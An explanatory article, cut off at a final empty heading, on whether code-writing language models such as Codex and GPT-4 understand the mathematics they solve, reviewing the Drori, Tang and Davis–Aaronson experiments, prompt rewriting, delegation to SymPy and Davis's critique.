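# Do language models that write code understand the mathematics they solve?

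## How a language model solves a mathematics problem by writing code

A language model is a computer program that continues a text. It takes an input text, called the prompt, computes a likely next token (a word, part of a word or a symbol), adds that token to the text, and repeats until it reaches a stopping point. Companies train these models on text that includes a lot of software, so the models can write programs as well as prose. Since 2021, researchers have used this ability to solve mathematics problems. The model reads a problem and writes a short program, a computer runs the program, and its output is the answer.

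Language models that write code to solve mathematics problems often get the right answer, but people disagree about what this shows. Some think that a model that turns a question into a working program has done the part that requires understanding. Others say that the software the program calls has done the mathematics. Much of the disagreement depends on which component performs which step and on what "understand" means.

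In *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence*, Davis distinguishes three ways a language model can approach a mathematics problem. It can state an answer directly, write code, or translate the problem into a formal language for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

### From the question to the printed answer

Problem 25 of the 1996 American High School Mathematics Examination was to find the largest possible value of 3x + 4y, given that x² + y² = 14x + 6y + 6. Art of Problem Solving's *1996 AHSME Problems/Problem 25* lists several solutions. In *A Neural Network Solves, Explains, and Generates University Math Problems*, Drori, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave the problem to Codex, an OpenAI model trained first on text and then on code, as part of a larger experiment on university and competition mathematics.

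Someone on the team first replaced the contest question with an instruction to use SciPy, a Python library of numerical routines, to minimise the negative of 3x + 4y under the constraint 14x + 6y + 6 − x² − y² = 0. Formulation means turning a problem stated in words into equations, function calls or a program. The person did much of this, including choosing to minimise the negative, which is how to find a maximum with a SciPy routine that can only minimise. Drori and colleagues label the solution "Manual". For most of their other problems, software prepared the prompt, adding at most a stock phrase such as "write a program" or some solved examples.

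Codex then wrote a short Python program that defines the function to minimise and the constraint, sets a starting guess of x = 0 and y = 0, and passes all of this to SciPy. Codex did no further work. The Python interpreter ran the program, and SciPy's routine moved the guess step by step until it found no further improvement. The value of 3x + 4y at that point was 73, which matches the answer key. GPT-3, an OpenAI model that answered the same question in words, gave 36.

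Delegation means leaving a mathematical step to a library, a search or a simulation, as Codex did here. Codex did not complete a square or solve an equation itself, and it did not receive the result, because in this set-up the model writes all of its code before any of it runs. One drawback, Davis points out, is that the program must handle whatever values turn up, even when the values in the question make the problem easy. His example is whether an object of complicated shape fits through a round hole. If the object is far smaller than the hole, the answer is obvious, but the code may still have to include the difficult geometry of a tight fit.

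Other systems show the model what its code printed. In a prompt from *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026), the task is to find the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9. The model may write one block of Python, which the system runs before the model gives its final answer, or it may skip the code and find the centre, (3, −1), in its own text. If it uses code, it must also interpret the output, and it can get this wrong. *ToRA* (2023), an early study of models that mix prose and code, records a case in which the program printed only an unevaluated expression beginning with "Max". The model still gave a definite value, which the grading script read as 25, but the correct answer was 87.

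The last step is to compare the system's final answer with the reference answer. Final-answer accuracy is the share of problems on which the two match, however the system reached its answer. A wrong answer can also match. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on training language models by reinforcement learning, converts answers to whole numbers to make them easier to check. One of its examples asks for the smallest x on the circle x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0, gives the answer as 11 − 2√6, and replaces it with the sum 11 + 2 + 6 = 19. Completing the square gives 11 − 6√2 instead, but those three integers also add up to 19, so the check would accept either answer.

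### Exact algebra, search and the argument by hand

Codex's program for the circle was numerical and used decimal approximations throughout. A computer algebra system manipulates formulas exactly. Drexel University's *Sympy*, a page of course notes, illustrates the difference with the square root of 8. Python's standard library returns 2.8284271247461903, which is only approximately √8, while a computer algebra system keeps the root in exact form and calculates with it.

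It can do this because its developers built the rules of algebra and calculus into it. SymPy is a free system of this kind for Python. According to *SymPy* (2016), the project's own paper, its derivative function applies the differentiation rules recursively to the parts of an expression, and its integral function combines several algorithms with table lookups. When these methods fail, as they do for xˣ, SymPy returns the integral unevaluated. *Explore Solvable and Unsolvable Equations with SymPy* recommends numerical methods for equations that have no closed-form solution.

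The circle problem does have an exact solution, and a SymPy program for it can be very short:

```python
from sympy import symbols, discriminant, solve
x, k = symbols('x k')
y = (k - 3*x) / 4
print(solve(discriminant(x**2 + y**2 - 14*x - 6*y - 6, x), k))
```

This prints −7 and 73, the smallest and largest values. Whoever writes the program has to see that 3x + 4y = k is a straight line for every k, that the extreme values of k belong to lines that touch the curve at a single point, and that the quadratic equation for where such a line meets the curve has a discriminant of zero. SymPy does the substitution, expansion and solving. A student using the same method on paper needs a page of algebra to reach the condition −64(k + 7)(k − 73) ≥ 0.

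A brute-force search tries every candidate in a range. On a grid it looks like this:

```python
steps = [i/100 for i in range(-2000, 2001)]
print(max(3*x + 4*y for x in steps for y in steps
          if abs(x**2 + y**2 - 14*x - 6*y - 6) < 0.1))
```

The program tests about 16 million points and prints about 73.03. The extra 0.03 comes from the tolerance of 0.1, which admits points slightly off the curve; with a tolerance of 0.01 the result is 73. Writing this program requires no geometry or calculus, only a way to test a candidate. The choice of candidates matters, though, because only four points with whole-number coordinates satisfy the equation, and a search limited to whole numbers would return 65, from the point (7, 11).

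Using SciPy's optimiser requires a different kind of knowledge. The user must recognise the problem as constrained optimisation, and should also know that such routines can stop at a local peak. This curve has only one peak, but on a curve with several, the same code could print a wrong maximum, and the error would not be visible from the number alone.

The solution by hand starts by collecting terms and adding 49 and 9 to both sides to complete the square. This gives (x − 7)² + (y − 3)² = 64, a circle with centre (7, 3) and radius 8. At the centre, 3x + 4y is 21 + 12 = 33. The expression grows fastest in the direction (3, 4), a vector of length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so each unit of distance in that direction adds 5. Every point on the circle is 8 units from the centre, so the maximum is 33 + 5·8 = 73, at the point (59/5, 47/5). This argument explains why no other point on the circle gives a larger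 value, which the grid search does not. The SymPy result comes closer to an explanation, because its exact calculation becomes a proof once the reasoning about tangent lines is added.

### Estimating a probability by simulation

A model can also delegate a probability problem to code by writing a simulation, which runs a random process many times and counts the outcomes. The standard example in this literature is three of a kind in poker, a five-card hand in which three cards share a rank and the other two differ in rank from those three and from each other.

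Finding the exact probability requires a counting argument. MIT's *18.05 Problem Set 1, Spring 2014 Solutions* (2014) builds the hand in stages: 13 choices for the rank of the triple, 4 for its suits, 66 for the two other ranks, and 4 × 4 for the suits of the two remaining cards, which multiply to 54,912. MIT OpenCourseWare reaches the same number by counting ordered deals and dividing out the repetitions, and gives 2,598,960 as the number of possible hands. The probability is therefore 54,912/2,598,960, or about 0.021128.

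Tang, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Probability and Statistics Problems by Program Synthesis*, had Codex write a program that draws a million random hands and prints the share that pass a test for three of a kind. This estimate of the probability varies from run to run. Its typical error, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n independent trials and a true probability p. With a million hands, the standard error is about 0.00014, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many hands. In MIT's solutions to a problem about shared birthdays, seven runs of 30 trials each gave estimates from 0.8 to 1, while five runs of 10,000 trials each gave estimates between 0.9003 and 0.9037.

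Because of this scatter, Tang and colleagues accept any simulated answer within 1% of the answer key's value. For three of a kind, this margin is 0.00021, about one and a half standard errors, so a correct program's answer would fall outside it in roughly one run out of seven.

The program they print is incorrect because it checks only whether some rank occurs three times, which is also true of a full house (three cards of one rank and two of another). *Big Two and n-card poker probabilities* (2023) gives the number of full houses as 3,744. Including them raises the probability to about 0.0226, which is ten standard errors too high and well outside the 1% margin. Yet Tang and colleagues list the solution as 0.021128, the exact value to six decimals, and Drori and colleagues reprint the code with the same figure as the "Program solution". A million random hands would seldom produce exactly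 that figure even with a correct check, and would almost never do so with this one, so the number almost certainly comes from the answer key.

If the test were repaired, the simulation would be useful evidence about the counting argument. A common mistake is to treat the two unmatched cards as ordered, which doubles the count to 109,824 and the probability to 0.042. A simulation would reveal that error, but it could miss a smaller one, because simulating a million hands cannot reliably distinguish a count of 54,912 from 55,000. It also doesn't show where 54,912 comes from. Writing the program requires knowing what the hand is and how to deal cards fairly, but it doesn't require knowing the rule of multiplying choices.

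### Four senses of understanding

*Foundation of Intelligence* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on word problems, divides the work of solving them into five abilities: understanding the problem, organising the steps, recalling similar cases, evaluating strategies and applying relevant knowledge. Calculation is not listed separately, although it is the step that code most obviously takes over. It helps, in the dispute about code, to separate four things that people may mean when they say that a model understands a problem.

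One part of solving a problem this way is formulating it. In the circle problem, a person supplied most of the formulation and Codex turned it into Python. In the poker problem, the prompt included the condition that the two remaining cards must differ in rank, but Codex left it out of its test. The code ran without errors, but it was a faulty translation of the problem.

Carrying out the method is a separate task. SciPy did it for Codex, but a model can also do it in its own text. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) includes a model's response to a problem similar to the circle problem, finding the largest y for which x² + y² = 14x + 48y. The model halves the coefficients, completes both squares and gets 49 without using a program.

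People, as well as models, may get that far and still be unable to justify the answer by explaining why it must be right. One solution on Art of Problem Solving wrongly assumes that 3x + 4y is largest at the highest point of the circle, where x = 7. It then assumes that y is a whole number and picks 73 because that is the only one of the five multiple-choice options with the form 21 + 4y. But y would then be 13, which is off the circle. Tang and colleagues found a comparable case in a program Codex wrote to calculate the chance that twin boys are identical. The program printed the correct value, 0.5, but did not use the information that both twins were boys. The researchers therefore inspected the logic of the programs as well as the numbers.

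The last ability is coping with variants of a problem. A perturbation is a controlled change that leaves the method of solution the same, such as asking for the largest value of 5x + 12y on the same circle. Anyone who has followed the argument by hand can answer 35 + 36 + 13·8 = 175, but a memorised answer of 73 does not help. Other changes require a new method. Replacing y² with 2y² turns the circle into an ellipse, so the argument from the radius fails. The SymPy program needs only the same small edit and returns a maximum of 27 + 17√14/2, about 58.8. In word problems the decisive change may be a single name. Davis quotes a pair of problems in which Jack gives Dorothy 31 pencils. If Jack started with 142 and the question asks how many he has now, one subtracts. If Dorothy started with 142 and the question is about her, one adds.

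## The Codex experiments of 2021 and 2022

Some of the earliest tests of code-writing models on mathematics used word problems like the one about Davis's pencils, where the arithmetic is easy and the difficulty is in choosing the operations. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, August 2021) tested Google models with up to 137 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The training data consisted of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia, and the code in it came mainly from web pages that happened to include some.

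### Word problems in Python

The problems came from MathQA, an existing collection that pairs each word problem with a short program in a special-purpose language. Austin and colleagues translated the programs into Python and discarded the 45% of problems whose program did not give the stated answer. They kept 1,883 of the remaining 23,914 problems for the test. One example asks when two people 15 km apart will meet if they start walking towards each other at 4 pm, at 2 and 3 km per hour. The model's program adds the speeds, divides the distance by the sum and adds the result to 4. A pocket calculator could do the same arithmetic, so writing a correct program of this kind is mostly a matter of choosing the right operations.

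When shown a few solved examples before each new problem (few-shot prompting), the largest model solved 33.4% of the test problems. After further training on 19,209 similar problems (fine-tuning), it solved 81.2% in Python and 83.8% in the special-purpose language. These rates are higher than they would be with one program per problem, because a problem counted as solved if any of the many programs the model wrote for it gave the right answer. In the companion tests on ordinary programming, the model wrote 80 programs per task. On one problem about water and acid, fewer than 10% of the fine-tuned model's programs were right, but adding a hint to calculate the volume of acid in the solution raised this to 40%.

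Austin and colleagues then gave the model correct programs from their set of short programming tasks, each with an input, and asked it to predict the output. Predicting outputs seemed to them "a prerequisite for claiming that the model 'understands' the programs it is synthesizing". The model was right 16.4% of the time, although it could write a working program for 59.6% of such tasks, again counting any success in 80 attempts. Adding two examples of inputs and outputs raised the prediction score to 28.8%. But the model scored 28.6% when it was given the examples with a plain English description instead of the code, so it seems to have got very little from the code itself.

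The test was hard because the model had to give the output immediately, without writing down intermediate values. Few people could trace a loop that way. Austin and colleagues concede that the test was perhaps slightly unfair, since they had not trained the model on a large set of program runs. A small amount of such training raised the score only from 16.4% to 20.8%. It also made the largest model slightly better at writing programs, which suggests that writing programs and predicting their output are not entirely separate skills. Still, this 2021 model could often turn a task into a program that it could not carry out itself.

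### Codex and the rewritten question

OpenAI's Codex had learned from far more code. According to the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI research, OpenAI further trained an existing GPT model on hundreds of millions of lines of code from public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. GPT models without this training solved roughly 0% of 164 short Python tasks, while a Codex model with 12 billion parameters solved roughly 22% on the first attempt.

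Later in 2021, overlapping groups at MIT, Columbia and Harvard tested Codex on university mathematics. Tang and colleagues collected 20 questions from MIT's introductory probability course and 20 more from a Harvard course and a website of brainteasers for finance interviews. All the questions had numerical answers, and they report that Codex produced a correct program for every one. They wrote the prompts themselves, in three main styles. The simplest rephrased the question as a programming task. Another added a relevant idea, such as an instruction to use Bayes' theorem. The third began "Write a large-scale simulation program to estimate", which steered Codex away from formulas.

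Some of these prompts already contained much of the mathematics. In one question, a cereal box is 30 cm tall and has 40 − h raisins per centimetre at height h, and the student must find the probability that a random raisin is in the bottom third. To do this, the student has to see that the number of raisins in part of the box is an integral, and that the probability is one integral divided by another. The prompt already set this out, with instructions to integrate 40 − h from 0 to 10 and divide by an integral from 0 to 30. The instructions mistakenly had h instead of 40 − h in the second integral, which would have given 7/9, but Codex's program used the right function and got 350/750, or 7/15.

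One question was about the odds of picking one type of coin from a drawer of three types. The prompt replaced these with 10 white and 40 black coins and supplied the definition of odds. Codex's program consisted of three comments and an instruction to print 10/40.

To measure the rewriting, Tang and colleagues used software that converts a text into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two such lists u and v is u·v/(|u||v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity between question and prompt was 0.80 for the MIT questions and 0.79 for the others. These averages don't establish the researchers' conclusion that only minor changes were necessary, because a prompt can stay close to the question in meaning and still add what the student was supposed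 to supply, such as which theorem to use.

The researchers say they checked the logic of the programs, but they accepted at least one other faulty program besides the poker one. It was written for a problem about the chance that at least 52.5% of 400 people in a poll support a candidate whom half the population supports. The instructions are to use the central limit theorem, which here approximates the count of supporters by a bell curve, and the listed solution is 0.16. The prompt repeated the instruction, but Codex wrote a simulation, which estimates the exact probability of about 0.171. Its answer would have been more accurate than the listed one but outside the researchers' 1% margin in nearly every run.

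Linear algebra suits this approach well because Python libraries contain most of the standard procedures. In *Solving Linear Algebra by Program Synthesis* (November 2021), Drori and Verma tested Codex on 30 questions from the textbook for MIT's course and 30 from homework for a Columbia course. The Columbia questions were not online, so Codex was unlikely to have memorised them. They report "perfect accuracy" on both sets, compared with 0% for GPT-3.

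To reach it, they ran each original question through Codex, executed the program and, if the result was wrong, changed the question and tried again until the result was right. In one case the first program left out the projection of a vector, so they asked for the projection explicitly. The next program computed it correctly, but the projection was the zero vector and did not show on the plot, so they asked for a marker. Other questions needed no changes. They entered one textbook question, about fitting a line to five measurements, word for word, but it already included instructions to subtract the averages, compute a covariance matrix and find its eigenvalues. The median similarity between the original question and the final prompt was 80% for MIT and 90% for Columbia.

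"Perfect accuracy" therefore means that the researchers eventually found a wording of each question that produced an answer they accepted, and they accepted at least one incomplete answer. The first Columbia question asks for the inner product of two vectors, each of which takes some matrix arithmetic to find. Codex's program prints the vectors, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, −1), but never computes their inner product, 4, which is the listed solution. Drori and Verma acknowledge that they often changed questions by hand, and that their method could not yet read drawings or produce proofs and derivations of several lines.

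### From 210 questions to 265

A larger study by many of the same people went through several versions. The first, *A Neural Network Solves and Generates Mathematics Problems by Program Synthesis* (Drori, Tran and colleagues, 2022), is dated 3 January and describes its method as "perfectly solving" university-level problems. It covered 210 questions, 25 from each of six MIT courses and ten from each of six topics in MATH, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) drawn from American high-school competitions.

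The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version in August 2022. By then Drori and colleagues had added Columbia's linear algebra course and raised the number of questions per MATH topic to 15, for a total of 265 questions, 175 from courses and 90 from competitions. They chose the questions at random, excluding any that contained images or required proofs. The MIT courses were single-variable and multivariable calculus, differential equations, probability and statistics, linear algebra, and mathematics for computer science. The headline result was now that the system answered 81% of the questions without anyone rewriting them.

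| Model and method | University courses | MATH topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 18.8% | 25.5% |
| GPT-3, few-shot, told to think step by step | 30.8% | 42.2% |
| Codex, zero-shot | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Codex, few-shot | 81.1% | 81.1% |

The paper reports 213 automatic solutions, which is 80.4% of 265. A rate of 81.1% on both sets would give 215. This small discrepancy does not affect the comparison with GPT-3.

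Zero-shot means the model sees no solved examples. Codex received each question either unchanged or with a stock phrase added by software. Some of these phrases suggested a method, such as exact algebra ("using SymPy") or an estimate from random trials ("using simulation").

One question was how much of a 100 mg sample of caesium-137 remains after 100 years, given a half-life of 30 years. With only "Write a program" added to the question, Codex wrote a program using the formula 100 × 0.5^(t/h), where t is the time and h is the half-life, and the program gave 9.92 mg. GPT-3 answered 50 mg, the amount left after one half-life.

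If the zero-shot program failed, the system moved on to few-shot prompting. It converted every question into an embedding of 2,048 numbers and used cosine similarity to find the most similar question in the same course that Codex had already solved. It put that question and its program before the new question in the prompt. If the answer was still wrong, it added the next most similar question, up to a total of five. This is answer-guided retry, in which the system tries again because a check against the answer key has shown that its answer was wrong. One calculus question, on the greatest power that a battery can deliver to a resistor, took all five examples. Codex's program then differentiated the formula for the power, set the derivative to zero and substituted the solution back.

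The programs for nearly all the courses used NumPy, a library for numerical work with lists and matrices, and most used SymPy. About half of the courses also used SciPy or Python's own modules for basic mathematics or random numbers, and questions with graphs used a plotting library. The added phrases mentioned only SymPy and plotting, so Codex used the other libraries without being told to.

### What the explanations explained

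Drori and colleagues also had Codex explain its programs. They gave it the question and the finished code, followed by the words "Here is what the above code is doing: 1.", and Codex continued the numbered list. The list describes the code line by line, which is useful to someone learning to program, but it does not show whether the code makes sense.

Codex reached the correct answer to a question about a growing sphere through two mistakes that cancel. The sphere's radius increases by 4 mm per second, and the task is to find how fast the volume is increasing when the diameter is 80 mm. The volume is 4πr³/3, so it grows at 4πr² times the growth rate of the radius. With a radius of 40, that is 4π × 40² × 4 = 25,600π. In the supplement that Drori and colleagues provide, Codex's program uses 80 as the radius and omits the rate of 4. It computes 4π × 80², which is also 25,600π, because doubling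 the radius multiplies the result by the missing 4. Codex's explanation describes substituting 80 for the radius but does not mention a problem.

The supplement labels that solution "Manual", so it was not one of the 213. A solution labeled "Automatic Zero-Shot" has a different fault. The problem is to find the composition of three functions, and the listed answer is the formula 3 sin(x²) − 2. The program evaluates the composition only at x = 2 and prints a number, about −4.27. In January, a prompt with an instruction to use SymPy had produced a program that printed the formula.

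### The part played by manual prompting

The claim changed from "perfectly solving" to 81% because the researchers changed what they counted. In January, they counted a question as solved if Codex eventually produced the right answer, even after a person had rewritten the prompt. The final version still reports solutions to all 265 questions, but it separates the 213 solved automatically from the 52 that needed manual prompting.

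Drori and colleagues call most of this work "question tidying". It included cutting references to film characters and current events, breaking up long sentences and restating questions as programming tasks. Some questions also needed several rounds of prompting to produce a clear graph. According to the January manuscript, a program may try only whole numbers if the prompt does not say that a variable can take any real value. The same difficulty appeared in the whole-number search on the circle.

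The researchers defend tidying the questions on the grounds that students already have the background this adds. Iddo Drori, the lead author, says in MIT News' *New algorithm aces university math course questions* that they might have to tell the model that a deck has 52 cards, or that "network" means a neural network and not a communications network. A student would learn this from the course, so supplying it to the model seems fair.

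Other prompts included the method of solution. One calculus question was to sketch the region between the curve y = 4 − x² and the line y = 0 and find its area. The prompt included instructions to find the points where the two meet and integrate between them, which is the method the question was testing. Because the paper groups the 52 manual solutions together, readers cannot tell how many needed only background information and how many needed the method. The 81% is the better measure of what the system could do without a person, and Drori gave MIT News a similar figure, saying, "Automation is now at 80 percent".

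The final version lists three types of problem that the method cannot solve: questions that come as images, questions that require proofs, and problems that would take any computer too long. An earlier version, however, reported that Codex had completed most of the simple proofs it was given, and attributed the absence of advanced proofs to the breadth of the study.

### Programs as a representation, and "human level"

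Drori and colleagues concluded that programs are a good way to represent mathematics problems as well as to compute the answers. They compared programs with the expression trees used by earlier systems. An expression tree is a diagram of a single calculation, with numbers at the ends of the branches and operations where they join. Any finite calculation can be drawn this way, but the tree can become enormous. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 takes 999 additions in a tree and a two-line loop in Python. Programs are also easier for people to read, since they can include comments and meaningful names, and models have far more of them to learn from. The researchers add that a program is a series of steps, so a model that writes one is in effect reasoning step by step.

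The experiment supports the practical part of this conclusion, but it does not show why programs helped. Drori and colleagues attribute the failure of earlier models to training on text alone. But in their comparison, Codex differed from GPT-3 in having both extra training on code and a Python interpreter to run what it wrote. To separate the two effects, they would have needed to have GPT-3 write programs too, or have Codex answer in words. Critics such as Davis give much of the credit to the software that the programs call.

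The claim of "human level" performance in the paper's title rests partly on the statement that a score of 81% is "comparable to typical student performance on these problem sets" at MIT and Columbia. The paper gives no student scores, and no students answered the 265 questions.

The other evidence is a survey about a different task, writing new questions. Fifteen students were given 60 questions, half from the MIT courses and half written by Codex. They were not asked to solve the questions, only to rate their difficulty and judge whether a person or a machine had written each one. They rated the two sets as similarly difficult and thought Codex's questions were equally likely to have come from a person or a machine. However, they were more inclined to attribute the course questions to a person, so the two sets were somewhat easier to tell apart than the paper's abstract suggests.

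## The case that the solver does the mathematics

The title of the final paper by Drori and colleagues credits "a neural network" with solving university mathematics problems. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected within the month. His *Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems* (2022) argues that the computer algebra system SymPy finds the mathematical solution "in all cases". People wrote SymPy by hand, building on sixty years of expert work on such systems. The network's role is to convert a problem stated in English into the right SymPy call, and the Python around that call is generally trivial.

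Davis calls the conversion a very difficult problem and Codex's success at it remarkable, and he accepts that the system was a major advance on GPT-3. His complaint is that readers should know which technology deserves credit for which part of the work. He also criticises a faulty program for an alternating series and suspects that the answer key guided the retries, but neither point depends on which technology did the solving.

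### A derivative from the definition

One of the published examples comes from MIT's single-variable calculus course. The question is to find the derivative of f(x) = (x² − 1)/(2x − 3) "using the definition of a derivative". That definition is a limit. One takes the change in f between x and x + h, divides it by h to get the average slope over the interval, and finds the value that this slope approaches as h shrinks to zero:

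f′(x) = lim (h → 0) of [f(x + h) − f(x)]/h

A student starts by putting f(x + h) and f(x) over a common denominator:

f(x + h) − f(x) = [((x + h)² − 1)(2x − 3) − (x² − 1)(2x + 2h − 3)] / [(2x + 2h − 3)(2x − 3)]

In the numerator, the product (x² − 1)(2x − 3) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves

(2xh + h²)(2x − 3) − 2h(x² − 1) = h[2x² − 6x + 2 + h(2x − 3)]

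Every term now has a factor of h, which cancels when the student divides by h:

[f(x + h) − f(x)]/h = [2x² − 6x + 2 + h(2x − 3)] / [(2x + 2h − 3)(2x − 3)]

Letting h go to zero after this step gives f′(x) = (2x² − 6x + 2)/(2x − 3)², whereas setting it to zero earlier would have given 0/0. Davis admits the algebra is laborious and fiddly, but the question tests whether the student can get from the definition to the answer.

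Codex received the question with an instruction to use SymPy. Its program amounts to this:

```python
from sympy import *
x = symbols('x')
f = (x**2 - 1)/(2*x - 3)
print(diff(f, x))
```

The last line calls SymPy's built-in differentiation routine, which applies differentiation rules without taking a limit. The output is 2x/(2x − 3) − 2(x² − 1)/(2x − 3)², which equals the student's answer once the two fractions are combined. It has two terms because SymPy treats the quotient as a product, x² − 1 times the reciprocal of 2x − 3, and the product rule gives one term for each factor.

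Codex could have followed the instruction and still used SymPy, which also has a function for limits. If f were defined as a function and h as a second symbol, the last line could have been `print(limit((f(x + h) - f(x))/h, h, 0))`. SymPy would still have done the algebra, but writing that line requires knowing what a derivative is. So Codex delegated the calculation and also translated the question wrongly.

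Davis found a similar mismatch when the system had to describe the graph of f(x, y) = 10 − √(x² + y²). It produced a three-dimensional plot. The expected answer was presumably a sentence, such as one saying that the graph is a cone opening downward from its tip at (0, 0, 10). Plotting software can draw the surface without anyone recognising it as a cone.

The paper's title also says that the network "explains" problems. For the derivative, the explanation is the program's four lines put into English: the code imports SymPy, creates a symbol x, creates a function f, and prints the derivative of f with respect to x. Davis calls such explanations "rather dreary and unenlightening".

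The researchers asked Codex only what the code was doing, so its explanation was likely to leave out the mathematics behind the answer. The rules for differentiating a quotient are in SymPy's source code, which was not in the prompt, so an accurate description of the program's four lines would not include them. A calculus student would want to know why the h cancels, or which rule SymPy applied and why it holds. To explain that, Codex would have had to add mathematics that its program does not contain.

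### The argument in steps

Davis's argument about credit can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Solving a mathematics problem means carrying out the steps that lead from its mathematical statement to the answer.
2. In these experiments, SymPy carried out those steps.
3. SymPy's methods came from the people who programmed it, and the network did not learn them.
4. Therefore, the network did not solve the problems.

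This conclusion is about solving. To conclude that the network also did not understand the problems, one must assume that understanding a problem requires carrying out the steps oneself, which Davis does not say in 2022.

The claim that SymPy did the mathematics "in all cases" is too strong. Codex used SciPy for the circle problem, random hands for the poker problem and a one-line formula for the caesium problem. Davis himself later reprinted a program from the same paper that does not use SymPy. In the problem for that program, a number x is drawn at random, with all values between 0 and θ equally likely. A statistician tests the hypothesis that θ is 2 and rejects it if x is at most 0.1 or at least 1.9. The task is to find the probability of a type 1 error, which means rejecting a true hypothesis.

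To solve the problem by hand, one assumes that θ is 2 and divides the combined length of the two rejection zones, 0.2, by the total length, 2, to get a probability of 0.1. Codex's program instead draws 100,000 random numbers between 0 and 2 and prints the share that land in the rejection zones. NumPy supplies the random numbers, and a loop in Codex's own code counts the ones that land in the zones.

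Davis calls the translation into code "almost trivial" for the derivative but "not at all trivial" for this problem. He adds that it is "safe to say" that Codex was closely imitating code from its training data, although he does not identify any such code. If he is right, the method came from the programmer whose code Codex imitated. That would still be a reason not to credit the network, but it would not support the claim that a solver did the mathematics.

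Replacing "SymPy" with "software outside the network" makes the second premise true of every case, because a computer ran all the programs. But the argument then becomes much weaker, because the Python interpreter can add, compare and repeat but has no built-in method for finding the probability of a type 1 error. That method was in the code Codex wrote. Davis's argument is therefore strongest for problems like the derivative, where a single library call solves the whole problem.

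Another reply is that people use the same software, and nobody takes this as a sign that they don't understand their work. An engineer may use Mathematica to solve an integral. One could answer that the engineer could do the integral on paper, given enough time. This is a real difference in the derivative example, since a student who has passed the course can work out the limit and might use SymPy only to save effort.

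As a general test of understanding, though, this standard is too strict. Many people who use the square-root key on a calculator have never learned a method for finding square roots, and nobody solves a thousand simultaneous equations by hand. We normally expect such users only to know what the operation means, do a small case themselves, and notice when a result makes no sense. We can test models for these abilities, and the results may differ from one model to the next. Drori and colleagues did not test Codex in this way.

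### GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Python

A year later, *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023) tested how well a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-4, used mathematical software. Wolfram Alpha answers mathematical and factual queries using hand-built algorithms and databases, and Code Interpreter lets the model write and run Python. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was on leave at OpenAI at the time. In *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins*, he describes the project as an "adversarial collaboration" between himself, an enthusiast for the near-term uses of language models, and Davis, who was often sceptical of OpenAI's claims.

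They wrote 105 new problems in three sets. Davis's "Arbitrary Numerical" set has 32 problems that use mostly high-school or first-year science in rather tedious combinations. One is to find the gravitational force between a hollow gold sphere and a hollow copper one. His "Calculation-Free" set has 53 questions that a person with general knowledge and a map could answer without pencil and paper. Aaronson's "Motivated Numerical" set has 20 problems, often more advanced, whose answers someone might actually be curious about. They ran the tests between June and August 2023, with these scores:

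| Problem set | Problems | With Wolfram Alpha | With Code Interpreter | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Numerical | 32 | 8.25 | 10 | not applicable |
| Calculation-Free | 53 | 30.7 | 34.2 | 22.6 |
| Motivated Numerical | 20 | 14.3 | 13.8 | not applicable |

Davis and Aaronson call the totals meaningless in themselves, because the choice of problems was arbitrary. They guess that a middling undergraduate would do about as well, but did not test any people. They are confident that either tool made GPT-4 much stronger, but they ran too few tests without the tools to measure how much the tools helped.

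The Calculation-Free questions leave a solver little to compute, and GPT-4 used Code Interpreter on only three of the 53. Eight of them are about what an astronomer on the moon would see during an eclipse. During a total lunar eclipse, for example, someone on the moon sees the earth's night side blocking the sun. Each question has eight options, so guessing would get about one of the eight questions right. GPT-4 got two right in the Wolfram Alpha run and three in the other. In another question, Joe and Beth each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other, and GPT-4 had to decide whether this is possible. It is, because the lake is about 300 miles long, but GPT-4 answered "No" in both runs.

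Using a tool did not always help. On twelve questions about whether three cities are in clockwise or counterclockwise order on a map, GPT-4 called Wolfram Alpha every time and got five right. In the Code Interpreter run, it wrote no code for these questions and got nine right. With so few questions, the gap could be due to chance, but calling Wolfram Alpha clearly did not make GPT-4 reliable on them.

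Davis and Aaronson labelled the errors on the numerical problems. They used "misunderstood problem" when a grader would say that a person giving the same answer had not grasped the question, and "wrong analysis" when the person had grasped it but set up the mathematics incorrectly. They admit that applying these labels to a machine is "reckless anthropomorphism" and mean them only to be suggestive. In the Arbitrary Numerical set, 16 of the 23 problems on which GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha scored zero have one of these labels, so most of the failures were in working out what to calculate.

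One of these problems is to find the angle between Sirius and the sun as seen from the star Vega. The angle can be calculated with trigonometry from the distances of both stars from the sun and the angle between them in our sky. The correct answer is 5.6 degrees. With Wolfram Alpha, GPT-4 answered about 0.005 degrees. With Code Interpreter, it replied that the angle depends on the time of year because the earth and Vega both orbit the sun.

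A solver can calculate accurately and still give a wrong answer, as happened with a problem from Aaronson's set. The task is to find the Shannon entropy of a random positive integer that equals n with probability 6/(π²n²). Shannon entropy is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the value that occurs. Here −log₂ p is log₂(π²/6) + 2 log₂ n. The first term is about 0.718 and the second averages about 1.645, so the entropy is about 2.36. GPT-4 with Code Interpreter answered 0.9265, which Davis and Aaronson attribute to a sign error. Subtracting the first term instead of adding it does give 0.9265, so GPT-4 correctly evaluated a wrong formula.

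### Failures at the interface

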